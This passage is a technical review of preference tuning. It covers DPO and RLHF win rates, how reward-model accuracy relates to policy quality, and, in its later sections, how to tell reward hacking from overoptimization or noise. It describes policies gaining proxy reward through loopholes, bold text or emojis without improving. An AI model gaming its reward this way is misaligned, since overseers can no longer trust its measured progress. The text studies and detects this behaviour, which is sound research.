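If a win rate is the right measure, the obvious step is to train on it. RLHF already does this in a sense, because under the Bradley-Terry model its reward is equivalent to a win rate with log-odds as $h$. Zhang and Ranganath tested this approach on Pythia 2.8B with two public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a judge model and used it both to relabel all the pairs and to compute win rates, so the labels and the judge agreed by construction.

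RLHF still did much worse than theory predicted. DPO also fell short when its penalty for leaving the reference model was weak, while supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses performed about as expected. The researchers then tested direct win-rate optimization with 72 combinations of dataset, $h$, penalty strength and source of preference probabilities. Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and in 19 cases the tuned model lost more often than it won. Giving the algorithm the judge's exact preferences didn't reliably help. In one case, the win rate was 70.5% with a learned reward model and 42.0% with the judge's preferences.

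The best predictor of win rate was how much each method had reduced its own training loss. This suggests that the methods failed because good policies were hard to find with reinforcement learning, not because the objectives were wrong. Zhang and Ranganath rank supervised fine-tuning as the easiest to optimize, followed by DPO and then RLHF, the reverse of their theoretical ranking. For now, their theorem is more useful for measuring policies than for training them, but they tested only one small model, and better algorithms or larger models could change the result.

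### Fresh pairs

The most direct way to make the pairs resemble the policy's outputs is to have the policy write them. According to Ren's analysis, this also reduces squeezing, because training then lowers the probability of dispreferred responses that are not already very unlikely.

Yan and colleagues compared four sources of training pairs on math problems. For on-policy responses, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 selected the best and worst. Off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy dispreferred ones came from another model, Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the tuned model's solutions full marks on two test sets.

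| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy pairs gave the best result for both models. The advantage was large for the smaller model, which did worse with entirely off-policy pairs than with no DPO. But the larger model came within a point of its best result with entirely off-policy pairs.

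Using on-policy pairs is not enough, however, because the pairs that caused Llama's refusal rate to collapse were also on-policy. The two responses in those pairs were usually too similar. For the math pairs, by contrast, Yan and colleagues took the best and worst of eight solutions and discarded problems on which all the solutions were good or all were bad. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Off-policy pairs with clearly different responses also avoided the problem. A developer should therefore check how different the responses are as well as where they came from, and generate new pairs as the policy changes.

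### Protecting the preferred response

Another remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss to reward a high probability for the preferred response. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more. In the four-response example, the term would discourage the "collapse" policy, in which A loses probability, but it wouldn't rule out the "no gain" policy, in which A's probability doubles. In Yuan's experiment on company filings, such a term kept the preferred responses probable, but the model lost 30 points on an unrelated task.

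Too strong a supervised term also limits what training can achieve. Zhang and Ranganath prove that perfect supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, when both responses in each pair come from the starting model, gives a win rate over that model of

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(\bar p(x,y))\big]$$

where $\bar p(x,y)$ is the average probability that people prefer response $y$ to one of the starting model's own. If the starting model's responses are all about equally good, there is almost nothing to gain. In the three-response example, the formula gives only 53.5%, compared with around 70% for the two policies described above.

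Developers can also reduce the push against the dispreferred response. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes a pair of responses that a reward model scores 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO treats the second as the loser, although it is nearly as good. Lan's method, MaPPO, uses such scores to reduce the push, and Lan reports consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2 and two other chat benchmarks. But reducing the push too far removes much of what distinguishes preference tuning from imitation. Yan and colleagues found that a moderate reduction, but not a larger one, helped a model write poems in a strict form. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the negative push may contribute to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar data.

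Ren instead proposes including the dispreferred responses in supervised fine-tuning before DPO. This makes them more likely at first, so lowering their probability later causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a conventionally trained one. After four epochs of DPO on both, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%, so how much this helps depends on the judge and on when training stops.

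### Choosing checkpoints by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. This lets a developer keep a policy from before the win rate declined, though it doesn't improve the training. If a run passed through the "real gain" policy on its way to "collapse", accuracy on the pair would be the same at both points, but the win rate would fall from 55.2% to 27.5%.

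The developer has to save checkpoints early and often, because in some of the summarization runs win rate peaked after a quarter of an epoch. Each evaluation also requires generating new responses and judging them. The developer should select a checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its win rate on another, because choosing the highest of many noisy win rates favors checkpoints that scored well by chance.

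## Accuracy of a separate reward model and the quality of the policy trained on it

In RLHF, developers measure accuracy on the reward model and win rate on the policy trained on it. A developer with a dozen reward models would like to pick the most accurate one instead of training a policy on each, which takes a lot of compute. How well that works depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

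### Picking responses and training on rewards

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n sampling, because it always picks the candidate with the highest true reward.

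Policy-gradient training, the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, changes the policy itself. Algorithms such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO make responses with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest case, where each response has its own raw score, one training step changes the raw score of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - V(x)\big)$$

where $V(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to the prompt. The step therefore depends on how far apart the rewards are and on how often the policy writes each response. Accuracy takes neither into account.

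Suppose a policy writes response A 20% of the time and B and C 40% each. It almost never writes D, which is gibberish. A beats the baseline's response with probability 0.8, B with 0.5, C with 0.4 and D never. One reward model ranks all four correctly but gives A, B and C nearly the same reward and D a much lower one. Another ranks C above B but gives A a clearly higher reward than the others.

| | Compressed rewards | Spread-out rewards |
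|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A, B, C and D | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0 |
| Accuracy on the six pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Win rate before | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Win rate with best-of-4 | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Win rate after one training step of size 1 | 52.03% | 52.98% |

The more accurate reward model gives the better result with best-of-4, but in training, the less accurate one improves the policy about 35 times as much in the first step. More steps would narrow this gap, but the KL penalty limits by how much. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the best possible policy for the more accurate model's compressed rewards wins only 54.2% of comparisons, compared with almost 80% for the less accurate model's spread-out rewards.

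### The first doubts about accuracy

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that larger and better reward models improved a policy's performance in mathematics by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from the same year, was designed to predict the outcome of RLHF from tests of the reward model that take less compute. Its predictions were checked on policies tuned with DPO, which is weaker evidence of how well it predicts the results of reinforcement learning.

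Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data, each with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each model served once as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much true reward a policy gained by optimizing the proxy, as a share of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly.

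The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but policies trained on similarly accurate reward models could still turn out quite differently. The setup also favors accuracy, since the reward models differed only in the amount of label noise. In practice, reward models differ in training data, size and architecture, and make different kinds of mistakes.

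How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on which response pairs were used to measure it. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good response and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward high rewards, where the reward model has to tell good responses apart. Accuracy on math pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on math prompts but only at 0.15 with PPO results on them. Wen and colleagues suspect that during PPO, training on one type of prompt affects results on the others.

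They also worked out what to expect if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. On average, only a fixed share $s$ of any gain in proxy reward from selecting high-scoring responses is then a gain in true reward. One can calculate this share from the accuracy:

$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\mathrm{acc} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

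Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. At 75% accuracy half of the gain is real, and at 90% about nine tenths is. But some of the reward models did not follow the expected relationship, and models with similar accuracy differed in how the true reward changed under stronger optimization, so their errors were evidently not just noise.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models scored relevance, factuality or completeness, with accuracies from about 44% to 77% depending on the task and the length of training. On all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. The researchers suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting.

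The evidence for a paradox is weak. Other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% on the three tasks, graded the policies. The most accurate reward models under test reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the graders were hardly more reliable, and a policy could score well by matching a grader's mistakes. The team also searched for the best result over many combinations of reward model and training length, and when results are noisy, the best one can easily fall somewhere in the middle of the range.

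### A plateau in PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most extensive comparison of best-of-n and PPO. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, math, safety and precise instruction-following. In most areas, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing yields 25%. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

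In the best-of-n experiment, Tülu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. The math part of the benchmark predicted results in math and coding especially well.

The PPO experiments used 17 reward models to train policies from the same starting model, then measured each policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version tuned with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies, so the benchmark was of some use for identifying poor reward models. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model. Within that range, a developer would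 gain almost nothing by choosing a more accurate reward model.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had a different origin from the policy. For example, one was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used to train the Tülu policy, which descends from the same base model but had different post-training. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, though a difference in origin had the larger effect. A weaker KL penalty didn't remove the problem.

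Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between best-of-n and PPO with other benchmarks as well as their own. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't explain why a reward model's origin matters so much. It also covers only one policy and only reward models that use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

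The plateau may have occurred because all the reward models were good enough for what this policy could learn. It may also reflect the team's decision to report the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which hides differences in how long training remained stable.

### Reward variance

A possible reason why an accurate reward model can fail in PPO is that it gives the policy's usual responses nearly equal rewards. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over responses that the policy writes to a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses:

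$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

In the example with four responses, the variance is 0.092 for the spread-out rewards and 0.00006 for the compressed ones. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy, with or without a KL penalty.

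"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to give a single excellent response a much higher reward than all the others. Low reward variance slows training, and that variance depends on which responses the policy produces, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.

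Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't solve the problem. It raises the variance a hundredfold, but it also amplifies the noise from estimating each training step with a limited number of responses. Such scaling didn't change the results in preliminary tests. The researchers put all reward models on the same scale for their main comparisons.

To test the theory, the researchers tuned Pythia 2.8B with RLOO, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order.

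| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
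| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the compressed reward improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate reward models. For about the first two epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the policy's true reward could start to fall.

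Across the six reward models other than the true reward, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. A combination of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. This makes sense because high variance speeds up learning, and accuracy determines whether the policy learns the right thing.

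These correlations make accuracy look less useful than it is. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing them can't establish which mattered. Only the artificially compressed reward, which is perfectly accurate but has very low variance, separates the two. It shows that accuracy isn't sufficient, but a developer is unlikely to come across such a reward model.

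Comparing accuracy on a fixed dataset with accuracy on the policy's own responses is more useful in practice. The reward model trained without any on-policy pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Training on reward models of this kind produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses, but their reward models were all trained on the same kind of data, so accuracy on one set of responses probably predicted accuracy on another more reliably.

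Four publicly available reward models gave a more realistic test. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, and the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in proxy reward but not in true reward. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best one for training either, and the best one varied by policy.

### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that how a ranking error affects training depends on whether the error shifts probability toward the wrong response.

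A response loses raw score in a training step, according to the formula, if its reward is below the policy's average. If the average is 0.4 and a reward model gives a poor response 0.1 instead of −0.5, the policy will usually still move away from that response. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, because the step is proportional to the response's probability. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign. The first kind can still do damage if the reward model underrates the best available response, or if a response resembles others that have high rewards.

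Some reward model errors can even help training. Suppose a policy produces an excellent response (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 30% of the time and a poor one (−1) 69% of the time. The table compares the first training step under the true reward and under a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

| Response | Probability | Change in raw score, true reward | Change in raw score, proxy |
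|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Poor | 69% | −0.386 | −0.014 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre response gains 26 times as much as the excellent one because it is so much more common. Even if the mediocre response reached 98%, with the other two at 1% each, its raw score would still rise about seven times as fast as the excellent one's, so the excellent response would become rarer. The policy gets stuck near the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that this can last arbitrarily long. The proxy is less accurate because it does not rank the mediocre response above the poor one, but under it only the excellent response gains.

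The error helps only if training runs long enough. After one step of size 1, training on the true reward has raised the average true reward in this example from −0.44 to −0.12, while training on the proxy has hardly changed it. A developer with a small training budget may be better off with the mediocre response. The proof also assumes that each response can change independently. If the mediocre and excellent responses are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the excellent one.

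The researchers found the same effect in a task with checkable answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the strict reward allowed it to learn both. In other cases, the half-point reward worked and the strict one failed.

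### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. For $N$ preference pairs, their harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y_l) < \max\big\{r(x,y_w),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward of a sample of the policy's own responses to the prompt. If a prompt has several dispreferred responses, the highest of their rewards takes the place of $r(x,y_l)$. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the dispreferred one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy forgives it if the policy's average is 0.5, since training would move the policy away from both responses, but not if the average is 0.25.

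The measure can't be lower than ordinary accuracy if both treat ties the same way. But it doesn't distinguish between reward models when the policy is much better than the responses in the dataset, because nearly every dispreferred response falls below the policy's average and nearly every pair therefore counts as correct.

To test harm-aware accuracy, the team trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, against 13 reward models each. They ran every combination three times with RLOO and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy was likely to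 generate didn't consistently help.

Even so, no version of accuracy had a correlation above 0.4 with the increase in true reward, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The results therefore don't show that any of these measures predicts the outcome for a given language model. The improvement from harm-aware accuracy is more credible because it appeared in several settings, including one that used a GPT judge's win rates instead of the true reward.

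The correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, most likely because the 13 reward models came from different developers and differed in many ways besides the amount of noise in their labels. When reward models differ only in label noise, accuracy captures most of what affects the policy's quality.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are language models that write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Such a model can choose correctly even when its explanation is poor. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went badly. The better response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points. A reward model that prefers it because of the bullet points is scored as correct, but a policy trained on that reward may learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic.

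They call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose explanation doesn't match a reference explanation. Their fidelity score counts only verdicts that are correct for the right reason:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

The team used several reward models to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. A response earned a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred it to another model's response and −1 if not. The table shows each reward model's score on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and the average score on eight benchmarks of the policy trained with it. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 on those benchmarks before training.

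| Reward model | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | Got worse during training |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| The same, trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| The same, trained on verdicts and explanations | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same label accuracy, and this was also true on two other benchmarks. The proxy reward rose steadily with both, but the policy trained on RRM-32B got worse while the one trained on Qwen3-14B improved. The best policy came from a reward model trained on its explanations as well as its verdicts. Most of the gains were in open-ended chat, while results in mathematics and science stayed level or declined slightly.

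Across all the reward models in this experiment, label accuracy had correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's average, depending on the benchmark, and the fidelity score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. But there were apparently only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large influence on the result. Recalculated from the published scores of the other six, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still has the higher correlation on every benchmark, but by much less. Its main advantage was that it identified RRM-32B, the one reward model that failed badly.

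The fidelity score also failed to predict policy quality when Qwen3-14B was trained on verdicts alone. The model's score fell by more than 4 points, but the resulting policy was no worse.

The reference explanations are another weak point. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, often after being told which response was preferred, and also judged whether other models' explanations matched them. The fidelity score may therefore partly measure how closely a reward model's reasoning resembles Gemini's. A check on 53 examples found good agreement with human judgments, but the sample was small and covered only one dataset and one reward model.

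### Evidence that accuracy does predict the result

Accuracy is more informative when the test pairs target a specific weakness. RM-Bench, a benchmark that Liu, Yao and colleagues published in 2024, varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, so a reward model sometimes has to score a concise correct response above a longer incorrect one. They found a link between a reward model's accuracy on pairs of concise and verbose responses and the gain in length-controlled win rate of the policy trained on it. This is plausible because length bias affects both numbers. A policy trained on a reward model that favors length writes longer responses, and length control removes the benefit of the extra length. The finding supports choosing a reward model by its accuracy on such pairs, but it doesn't show that average accuracy over all kinds of pairs is a good guide.

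*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses that are both of high general quality, but only one of which meets a particular user's wishes. The best reward model reached about 76% accuracy. To find out whether accuracy on these pairs predicts later results, Ma, Gao and colleagues used six reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Another language model judged whether the responses met each user's wishes.

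| Measure of agreement | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues conclude from these results that their benchmark predicts how a reward model will affect a policy. It did better than two older sets of personalized preferences, whose Spearman correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six reward models, a random order would give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking, but it can be high even for a mediocre ranking because it gives partial credit for every model in the list.

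The team argues that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs. That many pairs makes each reward model's accuracy fairly precise, but learning whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy requires more reward models, each of which needs another round of training.

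## When the divergence is evidence of reward hacking

Rising accuracy with a flat win rate can be a sign of reward hacking, which also raises a score without improving the responses. Other causes can produce the same two curves, and each needs a different remedy.

### Four possible causes

- Measurement noise may hide a real change. The responses have become better or worse, but by less than the win rate can detect. The developer needs more prompts.
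- The pairs may fit the policy's outputs poorly. The policy ranks the pairs better than before, but it writes responses unlike the ones in them. The developer needs new pairs, preferably written by the current policy.
- Overoptimization means that training has passed the point at which further gains on the proxy lower true quality. An earlier checkpoint is better than the latest one.
- Reward hacking means that the policy gains proxy reward through behaviour that doesn't deliver the intended quality, such as putting half of every answer in bold. The developer has to repair the reward.

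Researchers often treat overoptimization and reward hacking as the same thing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the terms interchangeably. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in the reward model's score with a fall in true preference, which is closer to overoptimization as defined here. Overoptimization describes the course of a training run, while hacking describes what the policy does. The difference matters in practice because a policy can hack its reward while still improving overall, for example if it learns to answer more questions correctly but also fills its answers with emojis.

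### Why the two scores don't prove hacking

The inference from the two curves to hacking has three premises:

1. Accuracy on held-out pairs has risen, so the policy earns more proxy reward.
2. The win rate has not risen, so the responses are no better.
3. A policy that earns more proxy reward without writing better responses is hacking its reward.

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well a policy ranks responses it didn't write, not how much reward its own responses earn. A policy may rank them perfectly while its own responses score no higher than before. Reward hacking would be a reasonable suspicion if the policy earned more reward without improving.

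Quality may have changed even if the win rate is flat. The win rate may be too imprecise to detect the change, and it is itself a proxy for quality, because an LLM judge can be biased. For example, if a policy's answers become more accurate but also more concise, a judge biased toward longer answers may give the policy the same win rate as before.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, similar curves are much better evidence of reward hacking. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows two tasks in which training accuracy rises sharply while test accuracy stagnates or fluctuates, because the model exploits loopholes. Training accuracy in that setting measures how often the model's own answers earn the reward, so unlike preference accuracy, it is a proxy reward on the policy's own outputs.

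### Measuring reward on the policy's own responses

A stronger test uses the policy's own responses. The experimenter samples responses from several checkpoints and scores them with both the proxy reward and an independent measure. If the proxy reward rises across checkpoints while the independent measure falls, by more than chance would explain, the policy is probably overoptimized and may be hacking the reward.

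The four-response example shows why the proxy score is needed. In the "collapse" policy, the probability of the bad response D rises from 10% to 60%. Suppose a separate reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, the same as their chances of beating the baseline. The result then depends on how it scores D:

| Reward model's score for D | Average proxy reward before | Average proxy reward after | Win rate |
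|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 46.0% → 27.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 46.0% → 27.5% |

Both rows have the same accuracy on the pair of A and B and the same win rate, but only the bottom row fits the definition of reward hacking. In the top row, the policy has lost proxy reward as well as quality, so training has simply gone wrong. In the bottom row, the policy has gained proxy reward by writing D, which the reward model badly overrates.

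DPO has no separate reward model, and its implicit reward can't be used for this test. Averaged over the policy's own responses to a prompt, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

DPO's implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, is zero when training starts and positive as soon as the policy differs from the reference model, whether its responses have become better or worse. An experimenter using DPO therefore needs another proxy, such as a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. If an LLM labelled the pairs, it can also score the new responses.

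The independent measure must not share the proxy's weaknesses. If one GPT-4 model labelled the pairs and another judges the outputs, both may reward the same formatting, and the two scores will rise together even if people see no improvement.

### The experiment that established the pattern

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran this test under controlled conditions. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

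The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For PPO, the gold score followed the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO. For best-of-n, it followed

$$R(s) = s\,(a - b\,s)$$

where $s$ is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $s = a/(2b)$. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also held up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies and more preference data both reduced the damage. A KL penalty mostly had the same effect as stopping earlier.

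Gao and colleagues also considered the case discussed earlier, in which the proxy's errors are independent, normally distributed noise and a fixed share of any gain in proxy reward is real. Then the true reward never falls, however far optimization goes. So ordinary errors in the reward model are enough to explain why an independent measure rises more slowly than the proxy, but a fall must have another cause, unless the noise has a very different distribution.

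They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) concludes from these results that developers need an evaluation outside the training loop, because the reward and KL curves on a standard training dashboard don't show the decline. That is right, but the paper wrongly describes the gold score as human preference. The gold score came from a model, so the experiment couldn't include a second source of error that Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the difference between what labels reward and what people want.

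### When the preference data run out

A flat independent score is harder to interpret than a falling one. Aouad and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no exploit. They model tuning as choosing the best of many responses whose quality is known only through pairwise comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

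While $K$ is small, letting the policy move further from its starting point allows a larger gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit on the gain only slowly. If $K$ is large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by about 41%.

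The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance. They optimized by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting the starting policy's responses, so the evidence for policies trained with reinforcement learning is less direct. Still, a plateau may simply mean that the policy has learned all it can from the pairs.

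### Reward accuracy on fresh samples

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so its accuracy on held-out pairs can't change, even if it becomes unreliable on the responses the policy now writes. To detect this, the experimenter can sample two new responses to each prompt from the current policy, have people or a trusted judge rank them, and count how often the reward model agrees.

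*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this decay in a toy task, where each response is a point on a plane and a very small network learns the reward. The reward model was accurate on samples from the starting policy. As the policy moved away, accuracy on its new samples fell quickly, and the true reward improved at first, then began to decline.

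They prove that the problem can persist with unlimited training pairs. If the reward model can't represent the true reward everywhere, it fits best where its training data are, and the policy leaves that region. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

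If the preferred response has become three times as probable and the dispreferred response half as probable, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The method needs no new labels. After each retraining, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT model.

In a summarization task with Pythia 1B, three rounds of this method raised the win rate over reference summaries to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rates were 70.4% for this method and 57.0% for PPO.

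It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but changing only the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more probable would have a weight of only 1.014. The toy task is good evidence that a reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes, but the language-model results are weaker evidence that reweighting corrects that loss.

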